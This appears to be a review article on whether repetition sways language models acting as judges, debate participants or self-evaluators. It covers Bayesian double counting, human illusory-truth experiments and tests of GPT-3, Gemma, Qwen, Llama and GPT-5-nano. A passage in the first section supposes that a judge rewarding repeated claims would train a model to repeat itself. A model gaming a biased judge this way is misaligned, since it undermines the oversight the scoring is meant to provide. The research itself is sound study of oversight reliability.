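# How Repetition Affects Language Models as Judges, Debaters and Self-Evaluators

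## Repetition, evidence and the three roles a model can play

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. These models now assess answers as well as write them. A model may grade someone else's work, argue about an answer in front of a judge, or check its own answer. In each role it works from its context, which is all the text available to it when it responds, and that text may repeat the same claim several times. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. If models do something similar, whoever repeats a claim most often gains an advantage, whether or not the claim is true.

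### Judges, debaters and self-evaluators

An LLM judge scores answers or chooses between them. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly, as using a model to evaluate things by predefined rules, criteria or preferences. In one of its example prompts, the model receives a news article with two summaries and must pick the better one without giving a reason. In others, it must give a score from 1 to 5, or answer yes or no to whether an article supports a sentence.

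Developers use LLM judges largely because expert graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they miss whether a story is coherent. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes using these judges to compare models, supply rewards during training, pick the best of several candidate answers, and label data. Their use in training has the widest effect. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. A program can score much code and mathematics, but not creative writing or the design of experiments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that developers rely substantially on human labels and LLM ratings in those areas. If an LLM judge gave higher scores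 to claims that were stated twice, many rounds of training would teach the model to repeat itself.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Suppose the question is whether a short program handles an empty list correctly. One debater says it does. The other points to the line where it fails, so the judge can check that line instead of the whole program. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. Some researchers also use the word "debate" for a discussion in which several models exchange answers over a few rounds and then decide by majority vote. Such a discussion has no separate judge, and the debaters themselves encounter the repeated claims.

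*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a debate judge assesses arguments rather than doing the underlying task. Elasky and colleagues distinguish a judge who treats a critic's words as a claim to verify from one who treats them as testimony to summarise. A judge who has already looked at the faulty line the critic points to learns nothing from hearing about it again, while a judge who relies on testimony may count every repetition as further evidence.

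In self-evaluation, a model assesses how correct or good its own answer is. For example, a model solves a word problem about train times and is then asked how likely its answer is to be right. Li and colleagues describe methods in which a model criticises its own draft and then rewrites it, and others in which a model supplies the rewards for its own training. They warn that biases can accumulate when one model both writes the answers and scores them. Repetition can occur without an outside speaker, because the answer is already in the context when the assessment starts and each further round of comment may restate it.

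Much of the interest in these roles comes from scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ask for supervision that stays reliable once models match or exceed people at the task. In practice, a weaker overseer often supervises a stronger system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much of the research uses the overseer's verdicts as a training signal.

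Laboratories use the three roles to very different degrees. LLM ratings are an established part of training, while debate is still mainly a research proposal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol of this kind in production. The argument for debate concerns future agents that work too fast for a person to review, or in fields the reviewer does not understand.

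### Four things that look like repetition

Experiments on repetition often change several things at once. Take a judge who has to decide whether a bridge closed in March.

| What the judge meets | Example | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | "The bridge closed in March. The bridge closed in March." | None |
| Paraphrased repetition | "The bridge closed in March. Since March, nobody has been able to cross it." | None |
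| Extra length without new content | "The bridge closed in March. Bridges matter to any town." | None |
| Agreement between several sources | The council's notice gives March; a bus driver remembers changing his route in March. | Some, depending on how the sources are related |

Repetition always makes a text longer, and LLM judges may prefer longer text even when its content is no better, a preference researchers call verbosity bias. An experimenter who adds three restatements and sees the score rise therefore cannot tell whether the repetition or the added length raised it, unless they also test a version with filler of the same length. Paraphrasing a claim about the bridge adds no evidence, but a reader who does not know where the sentences came from may reasonably take identical wording as a sign of copying and varied wording as a weak sign that two people looked at the bridge.

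The distinction between copies and agreeing sources is the hardest to draw from text alone. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examines it in news, where dozens of papers may run the same wire story. The paper counts three things as copies: verbatim reprints, edited copies with the credit or some lines removed, and rewrites that keep the content in new words. Independent reports rest on information gathered separately. Outlets can also collude, agreeing on a false claim without copying one another's text, so that their reports only look independent. The paper therefore separates how similar two texts are, whether one derives from the other, whether their sources gathered information separately, and whether the claim is true. Similar wording can suggest copying, but a copied claim may still be true, and a claim reported in different words may never have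 been checked.

Under the two-source rule, journalists count how many sources support a claim and ignore how many publications carry it. A sentence such as "most engineers think the bridge closed in March" differs from repetition because it states a majority opinion once.

### What a repeated claim is worth

Probability theory gives an exact account of how far a judge should move. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, state the rule for using it in terms of odds:

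posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and posterior odds are the odds after it. Odds of q to 1 correspond to a probability of q / (1 + q).

Suppose the judge starts at even odds (1 to 1) on the March closure and reads a report from a source that gets such yes-or-no questions right three times in four. The report is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (0.75 against 0.25), so its likelihood ratio is 3. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

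Now the judge reads the report in three newspapers. Treating each as separate evidence means multiplying the odds by 3 three times, which gives 27 to 1, or about 96%. This is correct only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the bridge closed in March, one report makes the next neither more nor less likely. Reprints don't meet this condition. Given the first report, the other two papers print the same thing whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio for each of their reports is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. Raising the odds to 27 to 1 is double counting, which means treating a copy of earlier evidence as new.

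A judge at 96% expects to be wrong about once in 28 such cases but is wrong once in four. Double counting can also reverse a verdict. Suppose a better source, right five times in six, independently says that the bridge stayed open. The correct odds for a March closure are then 3 to 5, or about 38%. A judge who counts the reprinted report three times gets odds of 27 to 5, or about 84%, and picks the less likely answer. In economics, *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people in much the same way and defines persuasion bias as the failure to account for possible repetition in the information one receives.

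Most real reports fall between a reprint and a fresh investigation. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, work out the intermediate cases for three reports that share a source and agree. Each report is right 65% of the time, and the cases differ in how strongly the reports' correctness is correlated. The last column here converts the paper's weights into the probability a judge should reach from even odds.

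| Correlation between the reports | Three agreeing reports are worth | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate errors) | 3 independent reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1 | 65% |

Even a modest correlation between sources removes much of the value of their agreement. For measurements with normally distributed errors, k sources with correlation ρ are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones, according to an older formula that Shao and colleagues also cite. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large k is, so at a correlation of 0.3 a thousand agreeing sources carry less weight than four independent ones.

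The first row of the table shows how a judge can make the opposite mistake. Its three reports have the same source label, but their errors are independent, as they might be if one newspaper sent three reporters to look at the bridge separately. A judge who counts them as one report because they share a label discards good evidence.

### When repetition carries information

Repetition should make a judge more confident in a claim only if the repetition is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, given everything the judge already knows. Independent sources meet this condition because each has its own chance of noticing an error. A single speaker can also meet it by repeating only claims that have passed a check.

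In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett describes a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three equally able neighbours. Anna has written one answer, and Beth and Chad the opposite one. The majority is a reason to side with Beth and Chad, unless the student saw Chad copy from Beth. An unchecked copy adds no evidence, but Chad may check what he copies. Barnett supposes that checking gives him an even chance of finding and correcting any mistake. If he also never spoils a correct answer, he hands in Beth's answer every time it is right and half the time when it is wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If Beth's answer alone justified odds of 3 to 1 that it was right, the two together justify 6 to 1, or about 86%. If Chad caught nine mistakes in ten, the ratio would be 10. The student can't tell from Chad's matching answer alone whether he checked it.

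Philosophers disagree about how to state the general principle. Jennifer Lackey has argued that dependent opinions tend to add support. In her view, a copier either exercised some judgement, in which case his agreement is evidence, or copied blindly, in which case he was never a rational equal of the others. Barnett replies that the added support depends on whether one could have predicted the second opinion from the first. His best case involves no copying. Millions of people who have never met judge the sex of a chicken by the same method, which is 90% reliable and which nobody ever misapplies. Their unanimous verdict warrants only 90% confidence, because the first verdict already fixed the rest.

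Predictability alone does not determine whether a second answer adds evidence. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer on one to five, and writes the opposite on a six. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but it is still worthless to someone who has seen Beth's. The likelihood ratio accounts for this without an extra rule, because Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong.

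The same test applies to the three roles. A debater assigned to one side will assert it whether or not it is true, so the assertion is not evidence, however often it is repeated. Only the debater's arguments can be evidence. In the version of debate that Elasky and colleagues use, the critic freely decides whether to agree with the proposed solution, so that decision is informative. Neither side may switch afterwards, so restating the position in a later round adds no evidence. A model that evaluates its own answer resembles the chicken-sexers because it brings much the same knowledge and blind spots to the second look. Its agreement with itself is evidence only to the extent that it is likely to catch an error it has already made.

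A judge often does not know where the copies came from. Weatherson (2021) argues in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that the right response to two experts depends on what one believes about how they are related. In the bridge example, suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the three newspaper reports are independent and that two of them copy the first. The probability that all three say "March" is then about 0.59 if the claim is true and 0.13 if it is false. The ratio is about 4.4, so the judge should assign the claim a probability of about 82%. This is lower than the midpoint between 75% and 96% because copies always agree and independent reports sometimes do not, which makes unanimity some evidence of copying.

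So 75%, 82% and 96% can each be the right answer for the same three reports. An experimenter who shows a model three reports under three outlet names, without making their origin clear, can measure how far the model's answer moves. The experimenter can call that movement an error only if the model was given enough information to tell that the reports were copies.

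## What repetition does to people's beliefs

Psychologists avoid the ambiguity of the three newspaper reports by testing repetition where it should not change people's beliefs. They show people statements in a setting that gives no reason to believe them, such as a true/false quiz. As Mikell and Powell (2022) point out in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, a quiz statement is just as likely to be false as true. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and anyone who finds it more believable on a second reading has made a mistake.

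### The basic experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino ran the first experiment on how repetition affects belief in 1977. At each of three sessions, two weeks apart, they gave people 60 plausible statements and asked how true each one was. Some were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and others false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). Later sessions repeated some of the statements and replaced the rest with new ones. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) recounts that people rated the repeated statements as truer at each session than at the one before, and that ratings rose at least as much for false statements as for true ones. Ratings of new statements stayed level, so people had not simply become more trusting over the month.

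Most later experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, people read a set of statements, often while doing an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, which may come immediately or weeks later, they rate the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. The illusory truth effect is the average truth rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones. Researchers usually rotate the statements, so that each is old for some participants and new for others, in case one set happens to be more believable.

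Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, used this design with 567 people, who first sorted trivia statements by topic. They then rated the truth of repeated and new statements on a seven-point scale immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. Repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The difference appeared at all four times but shrank as the delay grew.

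### How large the effect is

The largest summary of this research, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), combines 366 measured effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It reports Hedges' g, the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, with a slight adjustment for small samples. The overall estimate is g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If people's average ratings on a six-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.65, which is typical of the experiments described below, this amounts to about a quarter of a point. A shift of that size could change the judgment of someone who is unsure, but would rarely turn a firm "false" into "true".

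The estimate of 0.37 already includes a correction for publication bias. Ye and colleagues found that small, imprecise studies reported larger effects than precise ones and that few small studies reported no effect, as one would expect if researchers tended to publish only the studies that found an effect. The correction estimates what a very precise study would find, but it is less accurate when studies differ as much as these do. Many papers also left out figures needed for the calculation, including 136 standard deviations. Filling the gaps with the lowest or highest values seen elsewhere gives estimates between 0.35 and 0.44.

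Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) had earlier planned a meta-analysis but concluded that missing figures made a valid one impossible for the whole literature, so they published a catalogue of the studies instead, *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. These problems leave the exact size of the effect uncertain but cast little doubt on its existence. Henderson, Simons and Barr found the effect in a study whose hypotheses and analysis they had fixed in advance.

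### What weakens or reverses it

The size of the effect depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter a statement. The table gives Ye and colleagues' estimates for different kinds of study. A negative g means people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

| Kind of study | g | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
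| Unrelated task at first exposure | 0.42 | 213 |
| Judging truth at first exposure | 0.10 | 78 |
| No cue about truth at first exposure | 0.43 | 287 |
| Cue that the statement is false | −0.18 | 40 |
| Warning before exposure that some statements may be false | 0.34 | 163 |
| No such warning before exposure | 0.44 | 41 |
| Warning before the test | 0.38 | 66 |
| No warning before the test | 0.37 | 41 |
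| Verbatim repetition | 0.36 | 350 |
| Paraphrased repetition | 0.63 | 16 |

When people judged a statement's truth the first time they saw it, the effect of repetition on belief was so small that its confidence interval included zero. One explanation is that judging truth makes people recall what they know about the topic, so they rely less on how familiar the statement feels. This protection seems to wear off after about two days.

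A cue that a particular statement is false can reverse the effect. Such cues include phrases like "it is unlikely that", a speaker participants know to be unreliable, and feedback after the statement. Feedback at the end of the exposure phase had the strongest estimate, −1.12, but this is based on only seven effect sizes. Labels marking a statement as false or disputed made no reliable difference, based on five effect sizes. Ye and colleagues advise caution about results from so few effect sizes, and none of the estimates in the table adjusts for other differences between the studies.

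General warnings made no reliable difference, whether they came before exposure or before the test. If the effect came from participants reasonably assuming that a researcher was showing them facts, a warning should have removed most of it. However, Ye and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a warning before exposure helped. They suggest that a warning may add little once people are already judging truth.

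The figure for headlines may be lower because researchers who use headlines often do not select items whose truth is uncertain to begin with. Readers may also be warier of anything that looks like a social media post. In two experiments with 325 and 235 people, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) found that the effect was much smaller for claims phrased as questions than for statements, though it did not disappear.

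### Why a repeated claim seems truer

The most common explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. A statement is easier to process the second time. Ease and truth often go together in daily life, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. This misleads them when a statement is easy only because it was repeated. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which a readable font or clear speech raised truth ratings without any repetition. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect of repetition reversed after people learned to associate ease with falsehood.

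Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory explains the effect of repetition through links in memory instead. The words in a statement refer to things a person already has in memory, and the person judges the statement true to the extent that those things fit together. Reading the claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial links capybaras, size and marsupials. On the next reading the links are already there, so the claim seems coherent. The two accounts are compatible, because a well-connected statement is also easier to process.

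Comparing verbatim repetition with paraphrase helps to narrow down what kind of ease matters. If people relied on how easily they recognised the words, verbatim repetition should work better. If they relied on how easily they grasped the meaning, or on links in memory, the two should work equally well. Pillai and Fazio (2024) tested this in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* with real headlines about 36 events, such as a hacker's attempt to poison a Florida city's water. Their 262 participants read three identical headlines about some events and three differently worded headlines about others. Their later ratings on a six-point scale averaged 3.84 after verbatim repetition, 3.81 after paraphrase and 3.64 for new headlines. The data were 8.4 times as probable if the two kinds of repetition have the same effect as if they differ. This result favours explanations based on meaning or links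 in memory over one based on wording, and it is better evidence than the meta-analysis, which included 16 effects for paraphrase.

Fluency is one explanation for why repetition increases belief. Another is that people forget where they met a statement and credit it to a better source. If so, the effect should grow as memory of the source fades. Fluency should be greatest soon after exposure, so it predicts that the effect will shrink with time, as Henderson, Simons and Barr observed over a month.

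Simple familiarity is a weaker explanation for changes in belief about claims that people have never read. Mikell and Powell put false premises in a quiz and later tested statements that followed from them or conflicted with them. For example, the premise that no US astronaut had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986 conflicted with the true statement that the shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. On average, people gave lower ratings to true statements that a premise contradicted and higher ratings to false statements that it implied. Familiarity should only raise ratings, so it cannot explain the drop. The effect was weak in the first experiment, where the interval extended to zero, but clearer in the second.

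Zhou and Ding (2025) report a similar spread in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*. Their participants gave higher ratings to mistaken conclusions even when the original statements gave those conclusions no logical support. Zhou and Ding take this as evidence for referential theory, since linked ideas can seem to belong together even when one doesn't follow from the other.

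Response times suggest that repetition affects belief through several processes. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for "true" or "false" until one side reaches a threshold. In their first experiment, with 75 people, repetition shortened the time spent on steps other than deciding, such as reading. It also moved the starting point towards "true" and sped up the gathering of evidence for that answer. All three effects were smaller after a week than after ten minutes.

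Repetition also affects judgements that have nothing to do with truth. People like something more when they have encountered it before, which is called the mere exposure effect. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which liking rose until about 62 exposures and then fell. A higher truth rating could therefore be part of a general rise in ratings. To rule this out, an experimenter has to ask the same people to rate something else too, such as how important each statement is.

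### Each further repetition adds less

Ye and colleagues left out studies in which people met a statement more than once before the test, so their estimate does not cover the effect of many repetitions. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, 57 people read trivia statements 1, 9, 18 or 27 times and rated their truth a week later on a six-point scale. The average rating was 3.64 for new statements, 4.26 after one exposure, 4.78 after nine, 4.72 after eighteen and 4.87 after 27. The first exposure added 0.62 points, the next eight together added 0.52, and the last eighteen added 0.09. An earlier experiment with up to nine exposures showed the same pattern. In both, ratings followed the logarithm of the number of exposures more closely than the number itself.

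People's error therefore seems to come mostly from the first few copies. The judge in the bridge example, by contrast, multiplied the odds by 3 for every reprint, so the judge's confidence, measured in log odds, would rise by the same amount with each copy. The comparison is loose because a truth rating is not a probability.

Repetition can also backfire if people notice a motive behind it. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who placed the claim that microcredit reduced poverty up to seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. More repetition raised belief in the claim, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them and trust the speaker less, which lowered their belief. People have reason for this suspicion when a speaker openly argues for one side, but not when they read trivia statements in a random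 list.

### Implausible claims and existing knowledge

In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) found that repetition raised belief at every level of plausibility. Researchers had long assumed that it works only when people are unsure. The measured effect was largest for ambiguous statements, but they attribute this to the rating task, because a small increase in belief will seldom change the answer of someone who is almost certain that a claim is false.

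Researchers disagree more about whether knowledge protects people from the effect of repetition. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made claims seem truer even when they contradicted what people knew, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. But they checked participants' knowledge after the experiment, so the repetition could have affected the check. Fazio (2020) measured knowledge beforehand in *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods* and again found no protection.

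The 2015 paper also compared two models of how people reach an answer. In the knowledge-first model, a person searches memory and turns to fluency only if the search fails. In the fluency-first model, a person who finds the statement easy answers "true" without using what they know. Let K be the probability of retrieving the relevant knowledge, F the probability that ease settles the matter, and G the probability of guessing "true" when nothing else does. The probability of calling a false statement true is then:

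knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose that people have a 0.9 chance of retrieving what they know about a false statement (K) and a 0.5 chance of answering "true" when they guess (G), and that repetition raises their chance of relying on fluency (F) from 0.1 to 0.3. In the knowledge-first model, the share of wrong "true" answers rises from 5.5% to 6.5%. In the fluency-first model, it rises from 14.5% to 33.5%. The models differ most for falsehoods that people recognise easily, so those falsehoods are the best for testing which model is right. The 2015 data favoured the fluency-first model.

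Shechter and Klauer (2025) reopened the question in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*. They showed that the original knowledge-first model had more free parameters than the data could determine. They fixed this and allowed for the possibility that people retrieve knowledge more easily when a statement matches it than when it contradicts it. When they refitted both models to seven existing data sets, neither fit clearly better. They also noted that the 2015 study had counted a falsehood as "known" even if only 60% of an earlier group had answered it correctly.

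Their first new experiment gave 198 people true statements, plausible falsehoods and very implausible ones. The repetition effect, measured in standard deviations like g, was 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for very implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the fluency-first model did not.

The second experiment is less decisive. Before each statement, 126 German students read a hint that was either useful or irrelevant. For example, before judging whether a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine, they might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Useful hints made people much better at telling true from false, but did not change the size of the repetition effect. The knowledge-first model fitted better than its rival, but neither fitted well by the paper's own statistical test.

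On balance, knowledge seems to reduce the effect of repetition without removing it. Even in the experiment that best supports the view that knowledge protects people, repetition slightly raised belief in implausible falsehoods. The two models differ on who is at risk: repetition mainly harms judgments on unfamiliar topics if people consult their knowledge first, but makes even experts worse at telling true from false if they rely on fluency first.

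### Copies and independent sources

Most of these experiments present statements without a source, whereas repeated claims outside the laboratory usually come from someone. Pillai and Fazio tested whether people distinguish several sources from one source repeating itself. In their second experiment, 229 people saw each repeated headline three times, each time with a photograph of the person who had shared it. That person was either the same all three times or different each time. Truth ratings later averaged 3.81 for headlines with one sharer, 3.79 for those with three, and 3.66 for new headlines. In a third experiment, with 227 people, the three sharers each used their own wording, which should have made them look more independent. Ratings averaged 3.82 for three sharers and 3.81 for one person repeating the same words.

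Poor memory may explain part of this. When participants in the second experiment were asked how many people had shared a headline, their average answer was 1.92 for headlines shared by one person and 2.11 for headlines shared by three. However, the third of participants who remembered the difference best also gave both kinds of headline similar truth ratings.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had reached a similar result with news articles in *The Illusion of Consensus*. In one experiment, several articles said that a new tax policy would help the economy, citing either a different expert each time or always the same one. Across four experiments, people were equally confident in both cases. A student replication in a 2023 collection by Boyce and colleagues failed to reproduce this finding, which therefore needs support from other work.

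Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, had 78 American adults each judge 60 claims after reading social media posts. Almost everyone moved towards the consensus, whether the posters had reached it independently or from shared sources. On average, independent agreement was slightly more persuasive, but only 23% consistently gave it more weight.

Most of these experiments used only a few sources. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) used more. Participants first read one post for and one against genetically modified crops, then nine more in favour, in three groups of three. Every post came from a different news outlet. Half the participants saw a new expert cited in each supporting post, while the rest saw the same expert cited in all ten. After the first group of three, confidence had risen by similar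 amounts in both conditions. It then kept rising for participants who saw new experts but stayed flat for those who saw the same one. A second experiment, using posts against the crops, had the same pattern of results. The analyses included 132 people in the first experiment and 146 in the second.

The setting may explain why these participants noticed the copying while Pillai and Fazio's participants did not respond to it. Connor Desai and colleagues showed people a series of posts on one topic and asked for a rating after each group. Pillai and Fazio scattered their headlines among dozens of unrelated ones, and the names or faces were no longer shown when people rated them. A person judging an AI debate from a transcript is closer to the first situation, because the repeated claims are still on the page. But Connor Desai and colleagues tested only one topic and excluded people who failed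 a memory check on the experts' names. Some of those people may have mistaken one expert for several.

People can also understand dependence between sources when it is explicit. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,197 British participants, who took agreement as a sign of accuracy, but less so when the informants shared a systematic bias. But in earlier studies that Connor Desai and colleagues review, some participants said that an expert cited in many articles must be especially credible. That is reasonable only if the journalists chose the expert carefully instead of copying the name from one another.

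## Do language models rate a claim as truer after seeing it before?

The standard experiment relies on people keeping some memory of the exposure phase. A language model carries nothing over between separate prompts (the texts it is given), so to test it for the illusory truth effect, experimenters have to put the earlier exposure into its context. How they do this affects what the result means.

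### GPT-3 and a thousand people

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) reported the first direct test in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*. They gave the same task to 1,000 people in the UK and 1,000 simulated participants, each a separate run of text-davinci-003, a now-obsolete version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers wrote 100 statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome". Participants rated them on six-point scales for truth, interest, importance and sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful).

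For the model, the experiment had three steps:

1. An exposure prompt explained the scales and listed 32 statements, each with the scale to use. The model wrote out its ratings.
2. A new test prompt explained the scales again and restated every rating from the first step. One line, for example, told the model that it had earlier rated the interest of "Most frogs are green" as 2, "quite uninteresting".
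3. The same prompt then listed 32 statements to rate. Half were new. The other half were repeats, which covered all 16 pairings of a first scale with a second one.

Griffin and colleagues considered simpler designs. If they had used two unconnected prompts, the model would have had no record of the first when it answered the second. Training the model further on the statements would have preserved the exposure, but they thought this was closer to learning facts at school. They could also have added the test to the end of the first exchange, but the model had to write out each statement as it rated it, so each statement would have appeared twice and the prompt would have become very long.

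To measure the effect, they compared each statement's average rating when it was new (r) with its average after exposure (r′), and fitted a line:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

The offset is the change in rating for a statement that starts at 3.5, the midpoint of the scale. The tilt describes how that change depends on the initial rating. If the tilt is negative, statements with low initial ratings gain more than statements with high ones.

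For truth, the offset was 0.26 for people and 0.54 for the model, and the tilts were −0.15 and −0.18. On the model's line, a statement that started at 2 rose to 2.81, while one that started at 5 rose only to 5.27. The model's offset is about twice as large, but its 95% interval (0.22 to 0.95) overlaps the interval for people (0.12 to 0.39), so the experiment does not establish that the model was more susceptible. The tilt is also hard to interpret, because ratings near the top of a scale have little room to rise, and averages that are high partly by chance tend to fall when measured again.

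The other three scales helped separate the illusory truth effect from mere exposure, which should have raised all four ratings. Only the truth rating rose; the model's offsets were −0.20 for interest, 0.03 for sentiment and 0.00 for importance, and all three intervals included zero. People showed the same pattern.

These results rule out a general rise in the model's ratings, but exposure seems to have pulled sentiment and importance ratings towards the middle. The model's tilt was −0.19 for both, with intervals that exclude zero. On the importance scale, a statement that started at 2 gained about 0.3 points, and one that started at 5 lost about as much.

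Griffin and colleagues also looked at statements that participants had rated for truth in both phases. The truth offset for these statements was −0.07 for people and 0.00 for the model. The result for people agrees with the earlier evidence on judging truth at first exposure. The model's result has a simpler explanation, because its earlier truth rating was in the test prompt and it only had to copy the number.

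The main weakness of the design is that the model had a complete written record of its own answers, while the people saw one statement at a time and had to rely on memory. Even when the first rating was for interest or importance, the repeated statement came with that rating and a reminder that the model had given it. The experiment had no version that listed the old statements without ratings, so it could not show whether exposure alone was enough to make the model rate a statement as truer.

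The model's results also varied much more from one statement to the next than people's, and Griffin and colleagues caution that the result might not hold for other researchers' statements. The model's knowledge was also unreliable. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the maximum, compared with 2.0 from people.

### Four newer models in a social media feed

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, reused the 100 statements but replaced the written record with a simulated news feed. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts each. For each post, the model had to reshare, comment or do nothing. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and 15 others appeared once each. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale.

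The researchers tested three open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. They ran the open-weight models at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. They placed each statement among ten different sets of posts and ran each set three times. Across four rating scales, this produced 336,000 ratings.

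The table shows the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones, estimated with a statistical model that accounts for differences between statements and between feeds.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment | Bouleimen and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 | Illusory truth effect |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 | Mere exposure |
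| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 | Small illusory truth effect, reversed mere exposure |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not reliable) | 0.00 (not reliable) | −0.26 | −0.08 | No effect on truth |

Repetition raised both Gemma's and Qwen's truth ratings by about one point. Bouleimen and colleagues interpret the two results differently because Gemma's truth ratings rose more than any of its other ratings, while Qwen's importance ratings rose most. GPT-3 passed a stricter test, since only its truth ratings rose overall. All four of Gemma's ratings rose, so at least part of the increase in its truth ratings could be a general effect of familiarity.

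Even the difference between truth and importance in Gemma may come from where the ratings started. Bouleimen and colleagues also fitted Griffin's line, with 4 as the midpoint. At the higher temperature, Gemma's offset was 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance, so a statement in the middle of the scale gained the same amount on both. But new statements averaged 3.78 for truth and 4.52 for importance, and both tilts were negative (−0.365 and −0.550). The lines therefore predict these average gains:

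truth: 0.87 − 0.365 × (3.78 − 4) ≈ 0.95

importance: 0.88 − 0.550 × (4.52 − 4) ≈ 0.60

These are close to the gains in the table, so truth ratings rose more, largely because they had more room to rise. Gemma's results are therefore weak evidence that repetition has an effect specific to truth ratings. Ten of the 100 statements were opinions, such as "Bob Dylan is not a good singer". On those, Gemma's truth ratings did not reliably change, while Qwen's rose by 0.50.

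GPT-5-nano's truth offset was −0.06, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.02, so the data are consistent with at most a very small rise in truth ratings for statements in the middle of the scale. Repetition did make the model rate statements as less interesting, which suggests that the repeated posts affected it in some way.

Llama's average rise of 0.10 is less certain. Bouleimen and colleagues found that runs with identical prompts gave nearly identical ratings at either temperature, but their main analysis treats the three runs as separate observations. This double counting probably makes the margins of error too small. It matters little for Gemma and Qwen, whose rises are also large in the lines fitted to one average per statement. Llama's line shows a rise of about 0.26 at the midpoint, but most of its new statements started above the midpoint.

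The feed removes the record of earlier ratings, but the model's own reactions stay in the context. In a sample conversation in the paper, the repeated post said that some women see more colours than other people. The model ignored it three times, reshared it twice and then gave it a truth rating of 5. A model that has just shared a claim may rate it as true to stay consistent with its earlier reply. The new statements had no such history, so the comparison mixes the effect of repetition with the effect of having reacted to the statement. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the first encounter from that of the next four, because no statement was rated after a single appearance.

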